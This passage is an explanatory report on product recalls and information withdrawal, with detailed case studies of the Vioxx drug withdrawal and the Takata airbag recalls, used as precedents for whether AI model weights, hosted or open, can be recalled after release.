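# Recalling dangerous products and withdrawing published information: precedents for AI model weights

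## What it means to recall a product or withdraw information

A product recall is an effort by a manufacturer or a public authority to get back, repair or disable a dangerous product that people already own. Firms often recall drugs, cars, toys and kitchen appliances, under detailed public rules. Publishers, courts and governments have also tried to withdraw information, such as computer programs, design files, videos and, more recently, AI models. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous AI models from the market (O'Brien et al., *Deployment Corrections*, 2023).

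Someone who returns a physical product no longer has it. When the drug company Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, Canada's health ministry told patients to return leftover pills to their pharmacy for a refund, according to the Canadian Medical Association's journal (CMAJ, 2004). Merck also refunded US patients who mailed their pills back. Downloading a file from a website makes a copy, which can itself be copied perfectly and still works if the website deletes the original. Asking people to return the file would achieve little, because sending it back leaves a copy behind.

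### Recall, withdrawal, takedown and injunction

A recall is an effort to retrieve, repair or disable units that users already have. A withdrawal stops further supply of a product, file or model, whether or not anyone tries to recall the units already in use. The European Union's general law on consumer product safety, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), makes much the same distinction. It defines a recall as a measure to achieve "the return of a product" that consumers already have, and a withdrawal as a measure to keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market.

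The EU AI Act's *Article 3* applies both words to AI systems and widens the first, so that a recall includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system. That is sensible for software, where there is often nothing to send back. Read literally, though, the definition covers only systems that a provider has supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes anyone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist with a model on a home computer seems to fall outside it.

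American agencies use "recall" and "withdrawal" differently. For the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose rules appear in the eCFR's *Title 21*, a recall is the removal or correction of a product that breaks the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. A "market withdrawal" involves only a minor violation or none at all, as in normal stock rotation. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, uses "recall" more broadly. According to its *How to Conduct a Recall*, CPSC staff call all corrective actions "recalls", including public warnings, because the public and the media respond more readily to the word.

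Stopping supply and retrieving existing units are separate tasks. To stop supply, a firm deals with its own factory and the wholesalers and shops it already supplies. To retrieve units, it has to reach people it doesn't know. An older CPSC form, the *Monthly Progress Report for Corrective Action Plan*, lists the percentage of units corrected separately for the manufacturer, distributors, retailers and consumers. A firm could report 100 per cent for the first three groups and almost nothing for units held by consumers. The two tasks also have different deadlines under the CPSC's Fast Track programme. A firm must stop sales immediately, but has 20 working days from its first report to begin offering consumers a refund, repair or replacement.

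A takedown is the removal of a file from a website or platform, whether the host acts on a request, on an order or on its own decision. It closes one source of supply but doesn't remove the copies on people's disks or mirrors, which are copies hosted by someone other than the first publisher. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, says that platforms where developers share code and AI models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can put a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users by removing a model. More determined users can look for a stored or rehosted copy.

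An injunction is a court order that forbids or requires an act. In US federal courts, under Rule 65 in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, it binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, and only if they have actual notice of the order. The Supreme Court said in a 1945 opinion, reproduced by OpenJurist, that an injunction may not be so broad as to punish people who act independently.

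This limit matters even for ordinary goods. The law firm Steptoe describes a trademark dispute over illuminated signs in which the winner of a preliminary injunction began telling shops to stop selling the rival's sign. The judge clarified that the order did not allow this, because the winner had offered no evidence that the shops were acting in concert with the rival. With a file, the independent parties may be anyone. According to the appeal ruling, *2001 Corley* (2001), the injunction against DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, mainly barred the defendants from posting it on their website and from knowingly linking to other sites that carried it. Such an order does not bind a stranger who already has the file and acts alone.

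### The steps of a recall

A working recall has seven steps. Someone detects the danger, and someone decides to act. The firm then stops supply, finds the people who have the product, persuades or compels them to respond, remedies the product, and measures the result. An early failure limits the later steps, since a firm cannot repair a product whose owner it never found.

Detecting dangerous products often depends on users. The EU runs a website, the Safety Gate Portal, where consumers can report products they think are dangerous. The European Commission checks the reports and forwards them to national authorities where appropriate. Either the firm or an authority may decide to recall a product. In the United States, the FDA also grades the hazard, from Class I, where there is a reasonable probability of serious injury to health or death, to Class III, where harm is unlikely. A recall strategy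 then sets out how far down the supply chain the recall should go, whether to warn the public, and how thoroughly to check that the message arrived.

To stop supply under CPSC's *Recall Checklist*, a firm stops production, identifies the affected date codes and model numbers, isolates its stock, tells distributors and retailers to do the same, and contacts anyone waiting for a shipment already in transit.

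Finding the people who hold a recalled product depends on records made before the problem arose. EU law requires manufacturers to put a batch number, serial number or similar mark on their products or packaging. In a recall, firms must directly notify every affected consumer they can identify, and those that collect customers' personal data must use it for this purpose. If they can't reach everyone this way, they must publish the notice as widely as they can, on websites and social media, in shops and, if appropriate, in the mass media. Under the FDA rules in eCFR's *§ 7.49 Recall communications*, the firm must promptly notify the customers it supplies directly, who are often not the people who end up using the product.

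Once notified, the holder has to act. EU rules require recall notices to carry the headline "Product safety recall". They ban terms such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", and any mention that nobody has reported an accident, because such phrases make readers think the risk is small. The CPSC suggests marking envelopes in red ink and putting messages on credit card statements. These duties fall on firms, and a buyer who throws the letter away breaches none of them, so firms mostly have to rely on persuasion.

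The remedy a firm offers helps persuade consumers to respond to a recall. Under the EU regulation, a firm must normally let consumers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, at no cost to them, and must collect products that are not portable. Consumers may do the repair themselves only where that is easy and safe, and the firm must then supply the instructions, parts or software updates. A software update is the closest product law comes to remote repair, and it works only if the unit can receive the update and the owner allows it.

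The last step in a recall is to count how many units have been dealt with. Under the rules in the eCFR, the firm's status report to the FDA includes how many recipients it notified, how many responded, how many did not, and how many products they returned or corrected. FindLaw's *§ 21.7.42 Recall strategy* sets out the levels at which a firm checks whether its notices got through, from contacting every recipient (Level A) to making no checks (Level E). Results are usually summarized as a completion rate, the share of recalled units that the firm has repaired, got back or otherwise accounted for as remedied. Calculating this rate requires the total number of recalled units, which a manufacturer can take from its production records. For a file that anyone can copy, nobody knows that total, and it may keep rising after the recall begins, so even after ten thousand deletions there could be more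 copies than at the start.

### Model weights, hosted models and open-weight models

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The output depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on many examples, as the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, explains. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. The result is a file containing the weights. That file and a small amount of code, which tells a computer how to combine the weights with an input, make up a working AI model.

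Developers give access to models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other software can send it requests) without receiving the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run the model on their own machines. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training code.

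When someone runs a downloaded model, their own computer, or one they rent from a cloud company, does all the computation using a copy of the weights, without the developer's servers. The user does not have to log in, and the developer does not see the question or the answer, or learn that the model is running. This privacy is a large part of the appeal in fields such as healthcare and finance, where the NTIA points out that users may not want to share their data. It also means that the developer cannot switch the model off. Users can ignore a corrected version, and they can alter their copy of the original. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the safety tools that a developer might release alongside a model as trivial for its users to disable.

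A provider of a hosted model has far more options. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists five kinds, following O'Brien and colleagues: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown of the whole model. All of them depend on the provider's control of the servers. Shutdown is both a withdrawal and a recall, since new and existing users lose the model at the same moment. Providers may still hesitate to shut a model down, because customers come to depend on it and researchers may be unable to reproduce earlier results without it. A developer can stop offering open weights to new users, but Bengio and colleagues state that nobody can recall them after release.

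### Five questions about any attempt

Being a physical object or a file does not by itself decide how an attempt will go. Some products are hard to trace, and some files never spread far. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Can anyone trace the holders?
2. Can a holder make more copies at no cost?
3. Is there a control point?
4. Do the holders want to comply?
5. How long did the item circulate before anyone acted?

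Tracing who has a product or file depends on records. Product registration gives a firm its customers' names and addresses, which it doesn't get from a cash sale. A platform may log a download, but the log identifies only the first recipient, who can pass the file to others without telling anyone.

Even if a recall is weak, the number of dangerous pills or appliances falls over time as patients take the pills and the appliances wear out. A file does not wear out, and anyone who still has it can make more copies, so the number of copies can grow again even after every other holder has deleted theirs.

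A control point is a firm, office or platform through which most supply passes, so that an order to it reaches most users. Files can have control points too. GitHub, in a comment that the NTIA quotes, argued that even for material posted publicly "the default state is obscurity", because people find files with the help of platforms. But the NTIA also notes that Mistral AI released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to avoid control by any one party. Very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive takedown requests, whereas a small model can run on a machine that no outsider knows about. For open-weight models in general, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them as the main remaining means of control.

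A holder's willingness to comply depends largely on who bears the danger. The owner of a heater that might catch fire has a good reason to answer a recall letter, especially if it offers a refund. Someone who holds a file that could harm other people has no such reason, and may want the file for what it can do. Willingness can make up for poor tracing, because willing holders may respond to a public notice even if nobody can trace them. Holders who are easy to trace but unwilling have to be compelled, and a court order may not bind them.

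Delay makes a recall or withdrawal harder, though more quickly for some items than for others. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month in August 2026. At that rate, a week's delay adds roughly 700,000 downloads. Downloads give only a rough idea of how fast copies spread, because one person may download a model repeatedly and one download may supply a whole company.

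### Three measures of success

A recall or withdrawal can have three results, and each needs its own evidence. Closing the official source achieves only the first, which is that supply stops and people can no longer get the item from the publisher, the shops or the main platforms. The second is that existing copies are gone because holders have returned, deleted or disabled them. The completion rate measures this for products, but for files people can at best estimate it from where copies still turn up. The third is that harm falls, meaning that fewer people suffer the injury, loss or crime that prompted the effort.

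One of these results can occur without the others. A sales ban on a faulty heater stops supply immediately, but the heaters already in people's homes keep starting fires. Harm can also fall without any units being removed, if owners learn to use the product safely or stop using it. A takedown may not reduce the number of stored copies, but it may still keep the file from the casual users who would have done much of the damage.

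Harm is the hardest of the three to judge, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If an equally dangerous substitute is freely available, removing one item may change very little. The NTIA makes a similar comparison when it considers marginal risk, the extra risk that widely available weights add to the risk from closed models and other technologies. It warns that the existence of similar models does not justify distributing an unsafe one. Bengio and colleagues add that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk while the total becomes substantial.

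## Vioxx: withdrawing a drug

Vioxx was Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, a painkiller prescribed mainly for arthritis. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and swelling. COX-1 helps protect the stomach, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cited an estimate that such side effects killed 16,500 people a year in the United States. Vioxx blocked COX-2 but largely spared COX-1, so doctors expected it to relieve pain with less bleeding.

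The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate hearing after the withdrawal that, by the time of approval, trials in about 5,000 patients had shown no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes (Kweder, 2004, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*). More than 84 million people had taken Vioxx by the withdrawal and 2 million were still taking it, according to Merck figures reported by Connecticut Public (2004).

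### The VIGOR trial

The VIGOR trial tested whether Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen. Researchers at 301 centres in 22 countries randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to one of the two drugs. The Vioxx patients took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose that the FDA had approved for long-term use. Over a median of nine months, 56 patients on Vioxx had a confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar event, against 121 on naproxen. The relative risk (the rate on Vioxx divided by the rate on naproxen) was 0.5.

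More patients had heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen, but Bombardier and colleagues reported the results only as percentages, 0.4 per cent against 0.1 per cent, and described the difference as a reduction with naproxen rather than an increase with Vioxx. Five years later, the journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that those percentages represented 17 heart attacks against 4, and that the paper had left out three more, all in the Vioxx group. The corrected count was 20 against 4, a relative risk of 5.00. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 1.68 to 20.13, but even the lower end is a serious increase for a drug that millions of people took.

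The three missing heart attacks also affected a reassurance in the paper. Bombardier and colleagues had noted that 4 per cent of the patients should have been taking aspirin for their hearts but were not, and that these patients had 38 per cent of the heart attacks. They found no significant difference between the drugs among the other patients. With the missing cases included, those other patients had 12 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, a difference still just short of statistical significance, and the editors called the contrast between the two groups of patients misleading. A memorandum disclosed in litigation indicated that at least two authors knew about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The FDA did not depend on the journal, however, and had made the updated data public in 2001.

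The result was hard to interpret because VIGOR had no placebo group. Kweder explained that patients with rheumatoid arthritis could not have tolerated months without pain relief. Vioxx might have caused heart attacks, naproxen might have prevented them, or the difference might have been partly chance. Merck chose the second explanation, which its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, defended before the Senate Finance Committee in November 2004. He said that naproxen taken twice a day affects blood platelets much as aspirin does, and that two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory impairment had found no difference between Vioxx and placebo.

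These were real reasons, but if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented four in every five heart attacks. When a senator asked for the evidence, Gilmartin cited pharmacology and trials of two similar drugs, but no trial of naproxen itself. It was also plausible that Vioxx promoted clots, because it blocked COX-2 but not COX-1. COX-1 helps produce a substance that makes platelets clump, and COX-2 helps produce one that stops them clumping.

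Merck had VIGOR's preliminary results in March 2000 and gave the findings to the FDA in June, but the drug's label did not change until 11 April 2002, according to a statement in the records of the Senate Finance Committee. The FDA could not dictate the wording. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says* reports that Kweder told another Senate committee the negotiations took over a year. The new label described the heart attack result and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose, but it did not put the risk under "Warnings". Doctors went on prescribing the high dose as often as before, according to Graham (2004), *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*.

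### The APPROVe trial and the withdrawal

The trial that ended Vioxx's sale, APPROVe, tested a new use for the drug. Merck paid for the trial, which tested whether three years of Vioxx would stop polyps from coming back in people who had already had one removed from the large bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that researchers gave 1,287 patients 25 mg of Vioxx a day, an ordinary dose, and 1,299 a placebo. Comparing Vioxx with a placebo removed the ambiguity about naproxen.

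Forty-six patients on Vioxx had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Ten patients died in each group. The number of events was similar for the first 18 months, with 22 on Vioxx and 20 on placebo, but after that there were 24 on Vioxx and only 6 on placebo.

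Merck acted quickly. The trial's outside safety board passed on its findings on 23 and 24 September 2004. Merck contacted the FDA on the 27th, told officials the next day that it would withdraw Vioxx, and announced the decision on the 30th. Gilmartin said that the company could have kept selling the drug with a new label, but that patients had alternatives and the data raised questions. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, and Merck's shares fell 27 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*.

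### Why supply stopped fast

Merck had about as much control over Vioxx (rofecoxib) as a company can have over a product. It held the patents, so no other company could lawfully sell the drug in its main markets. In the United States, licensed wholesalers supplied the tablets to licensed pharmacies, which could dispense them only on prescription. Once Merck stopped shipping and pharmacies stopped dispensing, patients had no ordinary way to get more.

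Merck made some effort to retrieve the tablets patients already had. It paid for unused ones and, according to PBS NewsHour's *Merck Pulls Pain Medication Vioxx From Market* (2004), planned newspaper advertisements about the withdrawal. But it had little need to recover a large share of the tablets, because regular users would run out within weeks. Occasional users might have kept a few for longer, with no way to replace them.

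Patients also had good reason to cooperate, since they were the ones at risk, their doctors could prescribe something else, and hardly any of them had a need that only Vioxx could meet. Australian records give some idea of what they took instead. Vioxx and its main competitor, celecoxib (sold as Celebrex), had together made up over half of the use of anti-inflammatory painkillers there. After Vioxx was withdrawn, pharmacies at first dispensed more celecoxib to patients with subsidised prescriptions and then much less, while use of meloxicam, another COX-2 drug, rose over the following year, according to *Actions following adverse drug events*. *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* found that 189 women in a separate group switched to another COX-2 drug within 100 days, 108 of them to meloxicam and 81 to celecoxib.

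Some of the drugs that patients took instead of Vioxx had risks of their own, which makes it harder to say how much harm the withdrawal prevented. Bresalier and colleagues pointed to a trial in which patients on celecoxib had 2.3 times the placebo group's risk of serious cardiovascular events. The danger from Vioxx may also have continued after patients stopped taking it. The APPROVe researchers tried to follow their patients for at least a year after treatment stopped. Their final count, in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), was 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group. They concluded that the data were compatible with a risk that lasts for a year after a patient stops, although the increase in that year alone was not statistically significant.

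### What the FDA could order

Merck withdrew Vioxx voluntarily. In 2004 the FDA had no power to order a recall of a prescription drug like Vioxx, though it could ask a firm to recall a drug or go to court to have unlawful drugs seized or their sale forbidden. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it could also withdraw a drug's approval if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe, but only after giving the manufacturer notice and the chance of a hearing. If there was an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services could suspend the approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards. The FDA also had no general power to make a firm run a new safety trial once a drug was on the market.

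Congress filled some of these gaps in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The FDA can now require studies or trials of an approved drug when there are signs of a serious risk. It can also require a programme to manage the risk, which may limit who can prescribe or dispense the drug, and it can order a change to the label. For a label change, the firm has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it disagrees. Any discussions should normally end within another 30 days, and the FDA can then issue an order. Firms that do not comply can be fined.

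The 2007 Act did not give the FDA a general power to order drug recalls. In 2018 Congress let the agency order recalls of controlled substances, such as opioids, but Vioxx was not a controlled substance. To remove a similar drug from the market, the FDA would still have to persuade the manufacturer to recall it, move to suspend or withdraw its approval, or go to court.

The 2007 powers might have made some difference to Vioxx. A label change in the summer of 2000 would have been better than one in 2002, but perhaps not by much if Graham is right that the eventual change had little effect on prescribing. The power to require a trial looks more valuable, because a large placebo-controlled trial designed around heart attacks might have settled the naproxen question before a polyp study did so by accident.

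### The slow decision

Merck publicly announced the withdrawal of Vioxx six days after the APPROVe findings and four and a half years after the first VIGOR results. The drug had been on the US market for only about ten months before the VIGOR results, so most of its sales came after that warning.

There was a reasonable case for waiting. Bresalier and colleagues described a pooled analysis of 23 earlier trials, with more than 28,000 patients, that found no significantly higher risk with Vioxx than with placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. But those trials totaled just over 14,000 patient-years, or about six months per patient, and many people with arthritis take painkillers for far longer. Studies of medical records gave conflicting results. Kweder told the Senate that such studies are hard to interpret because smoking, diabetes and other risk factors also cause heart attacks, and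 that the placebo-controlled trials already under way were the best chance of an answer.

David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, told the same hearing that the agency applied the wrong standard of proof to drugs already on sale. He said it protected patients by requiring about 95 per cent certainty that a drug worked before approving it, but then protected the drug by requiring the same certainty that it was dangerous before acting against it. He also blamed the FDA's structure, in which the office that had approved a drug decided whether to act against it. He noted that the FDA had approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis as late as August 2004.

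Graham had his own study of Vioxx by then, and said that managers pressed him to soften its conclusions. Kweder said that colleagues questioned Graham's methods and that he revised the conclusions voluntarily. Gilmartin said that the study played no part in Merck's decision to withdraw the drug.

### How many people did Vioxx harm?

Graham gave the Senate two estimates of the extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths that Vioxx had caused in the United States. The lower one, nearly 28,000, came from his own study of records from Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation in California. He and his colleagues later published it as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005). Among 1.39 million people who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers between 1999 and 2001, they found 8,143 who had a heart attack or died suddenly, and compared each with up to four similar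 people who had not. The odds of an event were 1.47 times as high for current users of Vioxx at ordinary doses as for users of celecoxib, and 3.58 times as high above 25 mg a day. If that is right, patients who switched from Vioxx to celecoxib were better off, whatever celecoxib's own risks.

The higher estimate was 88,000 to 139,000 cases, and the published paper used almost the same range. It rests on Merck's trials and a simple calculation:

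excess cases = person-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)

US pharmacies had dispensed 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions, 17.6 per cent of them for the high dose. Graham and his colleagues used a relative risk of 5 for the high dose, from VIGOR, and 2 for the ordinary dose, from APPROVe. They took a background rate of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years from studies of people on similar painkillers. Averaged over both doses, the relative risks imply about one and a half extra heart attacks for each one that would have happened anyway. The published totals fit these inputs if each prescription covered about 25 days.

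Merck and the FDA both disputed the number. The Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer’s Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events* reports Gilmartin's position that nobody could estimate the total from the data then available. Parts of the calculation are shaky. The relative risk of 5 comes from a comparison with naproxen in which the naproxen group had only four heart attacks, and any protective effect of naproxen would inflate the ratio. The Kaiser study avoids that problem, but only 68 of its 8,143 cases were current users of Vioxx, ten of them on the high dose. At ordinary doses, the confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 2.17, which barely includes no effect.

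A larger doubt is that the calculation applies the doubled risk from the first tablet, yet the APPROVe groups did not clearly separate for 18 months. If short courses of Vioxx were harmless, the true total could be far lower. But most of the evidence suggests that short courses were harmful too. Other researchers pooled trials of Vioxx, with 52 heart attacks among patients taking it and 12 in the control groups, and found an increase in short trials as well as long ones, according to a summary in *Tips from Other Journals*. In the Kaiser study, patients who had an event on ordinary doses had been taking Vioxx for an average of 113 days. The final analysis of APPROVe also fitted an early increase better than a delayed one. The trial had only 42 events in its first 18 months, too few to rule out a doubled risk in that period.

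Graham's claim that 30 to 40 per cent of these patients probably died has less direct support. Cardiovascular death rates were similar with and without Vioxx in both VIGOR and APPROVe, though neither trial was large enough to settle the question. The evidence seems to support an estimate of tens of thousands of extra heart attacks and sudden deaths, but nobody can give a reliable figure. These people had already been harmed when Vioxx was withdrawn on 30 September 2004, so the withdrawal could not help them.

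### Few drug withdrawals are worldwide

Vioxx is an unusually favorable example of what a drug withdrawal can achieve. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers prescription medicines that companies or authorities withdrew for safety reasons, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. It draws on regulators' records, reference books and the medical literature.

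| Where the product was withdrawn | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 43 | 9% |
| Two or more countries, but not worldwide | 240 | 52% |
| One country only | 179 | 39% |

These figures probably overstate the leftover supply, because a drug sold in only a few countries could not be withdrawn in the rest. Still, the regional pattern suggests that many drugs stayed on sale somewhere after another country had judged them too dangerous. Excluding worldwide withdrawals, Onakpoya and colleagues counted 309 products withdrawn in Europe and 63 in Africa, where many regulators have few resources for monitoring drugs. Some medicines even keep official backing after a withdrawal elsewhere, as the title of another study, *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, indicates.

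Merck could withdraw Vioxx worldwide because it was the supplier everywhere, whereas a national regulator's decision applies only in its own country. When many companies make an old drug, no single company can withdraw it everywhere, and each country may have to act for itself.

The speed of Vioxx's withdrawal was fairly ordinary. Onakpoya and colleagues found a median gap of six years between the first published report of a side effect and the first withdrawal anywhere, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Vioxx was withdrawn a little under four years after VIGOR was published. They also found that side effects of newer drugs came to light sooner after launch, but that earlier reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals.

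The evidence against Vioxx was unusually strong. In 71 per cent of the withdrawals, the best evidence was case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. Only about 6 per cent rested on a randomized trial. Case reports work well for a rare and striking injury, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young person. They are much less useful when a drug makes a common condition more frequent, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the painkiller.

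## Takata airbags and other vehicle recalls

Regular users of Vioxx would have run out of the drug within weeks of its withdrawal, but a car with a dangerous part can stay on the road for twenty years, so the manufacturer has to find its owner. Cars are among the easier products to trace because each has its own identification number and state governments register the owners.

### How a US vehicle recall works

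A recall starts when a manufacturer reports a safety defect, or a breach of a federal safety standard, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Within 60 days the manufacturer must send a first-class letter to every registered owner it can reasonably identify, even if it has no repair ready yet. Most manufacturers buy the names and addresses from data companies, which get them from state departments of motor vehicles (DMVs). The owner takes the car to a dealer, who repairs it for free, and the manufacturer reports its progress to NHTSA every quarter. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress, describes this process and its weak points.

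A weakness of recalls is that owners often receive the letter before the parts are available. NHTSA (2026) calculates that manufacturers had a final repair ready within 60 days for 79 per cent of vehicle recalls between 2021 and 2025, but those recalls covered only 53 per cent of the recalled vehicles. Larger recalls therefore tended to take longer.

NHTSA can seek fines, require further notices to owners, and order a recall if a manufacturer will not start one voluntarily. General Motors argued for four years that the Takata airbags in some of its trucks and SUVs were different enough to be safe. NHTSA rejected the argument in November 2020, and the company had to recall 5.9 million vehicles, according to Consumer Reports' *Takata Airbag Recall*.

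The agency cannot force owners to have their cars repaired, and an owner who ignores every letter can generally go on driving. Federal law forbids dealers to sell new cars with unrepaired recall defects but lets them sell used ones, though rental companies may not sell them. A person who buys a used car may not know about the defect.

### How many vehicles get repaired

For vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022, the weighted average completion rate was 65.8 per cent. The rate for vehicles up to three years old is generally around 87 per cent, and it falls as they age. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer knows who bought them. Older cars change hands, and their owners tend to use independent garages that are not required to do recall repairs.

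Other recalled products do much worse. The table gives NHTSA's average completion rates by the year in which the recall began.

| Product | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 61.5% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 73.4% |
| Child seats | 7.9% | 9.7% | 20.6% | 57.3% |
| Other equipment | 19.7% | 39.7% | 27.1% | 25.4% |
| Tires | 8.6% | 5.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% |

NHTSA attributes the gap mainly to registration, which gives manufacturers far better information about car owners than about buyers of tires or child seats. That seems right, since people have as much reason to replace a dangerous tire as dangerous brakes. Part of the gap may be harmless, because drivers throw away worn tires without telling the manufacturer. The 2024 figure for child seats is too far above the earlier ones to be safely treated as a trend.

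### The Takata defect

An airbag inflator is a metal cartridge filled with wafers of propellant, which burn in a crash and fill the bag with gas. The Japanese supplier Takata used a propellant based on ammonium nitrate, often without a drying agent. Over the years, moisture and changes in temperature break this propellant down. It can then burn too violently, even in a minor crash, and burst the cartridge, throwing metal fragments at the vehicle's occupants.

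According to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* of February 2026, manufacturers had recalled more than 67 million Takata airbags in the United States, and there had been 28 confirmed deaths and at least 400 reported injuries. The airbags were in more than 42 million vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Worldwide, manufacturers had recalled more than 100 million inflators by 2024, and Carrier Management (2024) reported more than 30 deaths.

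The early recalls went badly. Honda had recalled some cars by 2008. For months in 2014, NHTSA let manufacturers limit several recalls to particular regions, then in November demanded that they extend these nationwide. By then, manufacturers had repaired about 6 per cent of the affected vehicles, according to a Bloomberg calculation in Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). Takata objected that a wider recall could worsen the shortage of parts and so lead to deaths.

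Replacement inflators were scarce. Each had to be designed for a particular airbag unit, so a part made for one car would not fit another. Mays (2015) explained in *Takata Recall Update* that some replacements were identical to the faulty originals. NHTSA still wanted owners to accept them because a new inflator had not yet been exposed to years of heat and moisture, but those owners would have to return later for a permanent repair.

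### The 2015 order

On 3 November 2015 Takata agreed to a consent order, a settlement that NHTSA could enforce. Takata had to pay $70 million, and another $130 million if it broke its commitments. It also had to phase out the risky inflators and recall all those already on the road unless it could prove they were safe. A second order coordinated the carmakers' recalls and eventually sorted the vehicles into 12 priority groups, so that scarce parts went first to the most dangerous ones. An independent monitor, John Buretta, oversaw the work.

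In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to deceiving carmakers about the safety of its airbags and filed for bankruptcy. The recall continued because the carmakers were responsible for repairing the vehicles they had sold, though they were often late. The 2015 order set a target of repairing nearly 20 million inflators by the end of 2017, and more than 7 million of them were still unrepaired after the deadline, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Regulators Slam Low Takata Air Bag Recall Rate by Carmakers* (2018).

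The next table tracks the US recall as a whole. The first row comes from Mays, the last from Consumer Reports, and the others from Claims Journal (2018), Axios (2020) and NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021).

| Date | Airbags under recall | Repaired or accounted for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 23.4 million | 5.3 million | 22.5% |
| March 2018 | about 50 million | about 21 million | 42% |
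| January 2020 | about 56 million | 36 million | 64% |
| January 2021 | about 67 million | about 50 million | 75% |
| Mid-2026 | 67 million | about 61 million | 91% |

The number under recall nearly tripled over this period, so the early percentages understate how much work the carmakers had done. The later ones may overstate the number of repairs. Carmakers made nearly 5 million repairs in 2020, yet the total rose by about 14 million, most likely because the 2021 figure includes airbags "otherwise accounted for", such as those in scrapped cars. Scrapped cars endanger nobody, but carmakers also lose track of stolen and exported cars, which people may still be driving. NHTSA notes that at one stage as many as 30 per cent of the recalled Takata vehicles were counted as unreachable for various reasons.

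### What raised the completion rate

Most of the evidence on methods comes from the monitor, Buretta. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020) found that campaigns without wide-ranging outreach typically levelled off with about 60 per cent of vehicles repaired. By then the owners who were easy to reach had responded, and the manufacturer often had the wrong contact details for the rest. Between 20 and 30 per cent of the ownership records for unrepaired vehicles changed within a year. Once a campaign passed 60 per cent, registration data was wrong for roughly half of the remaining vehicles, even when the manufacturer updated it frequently.

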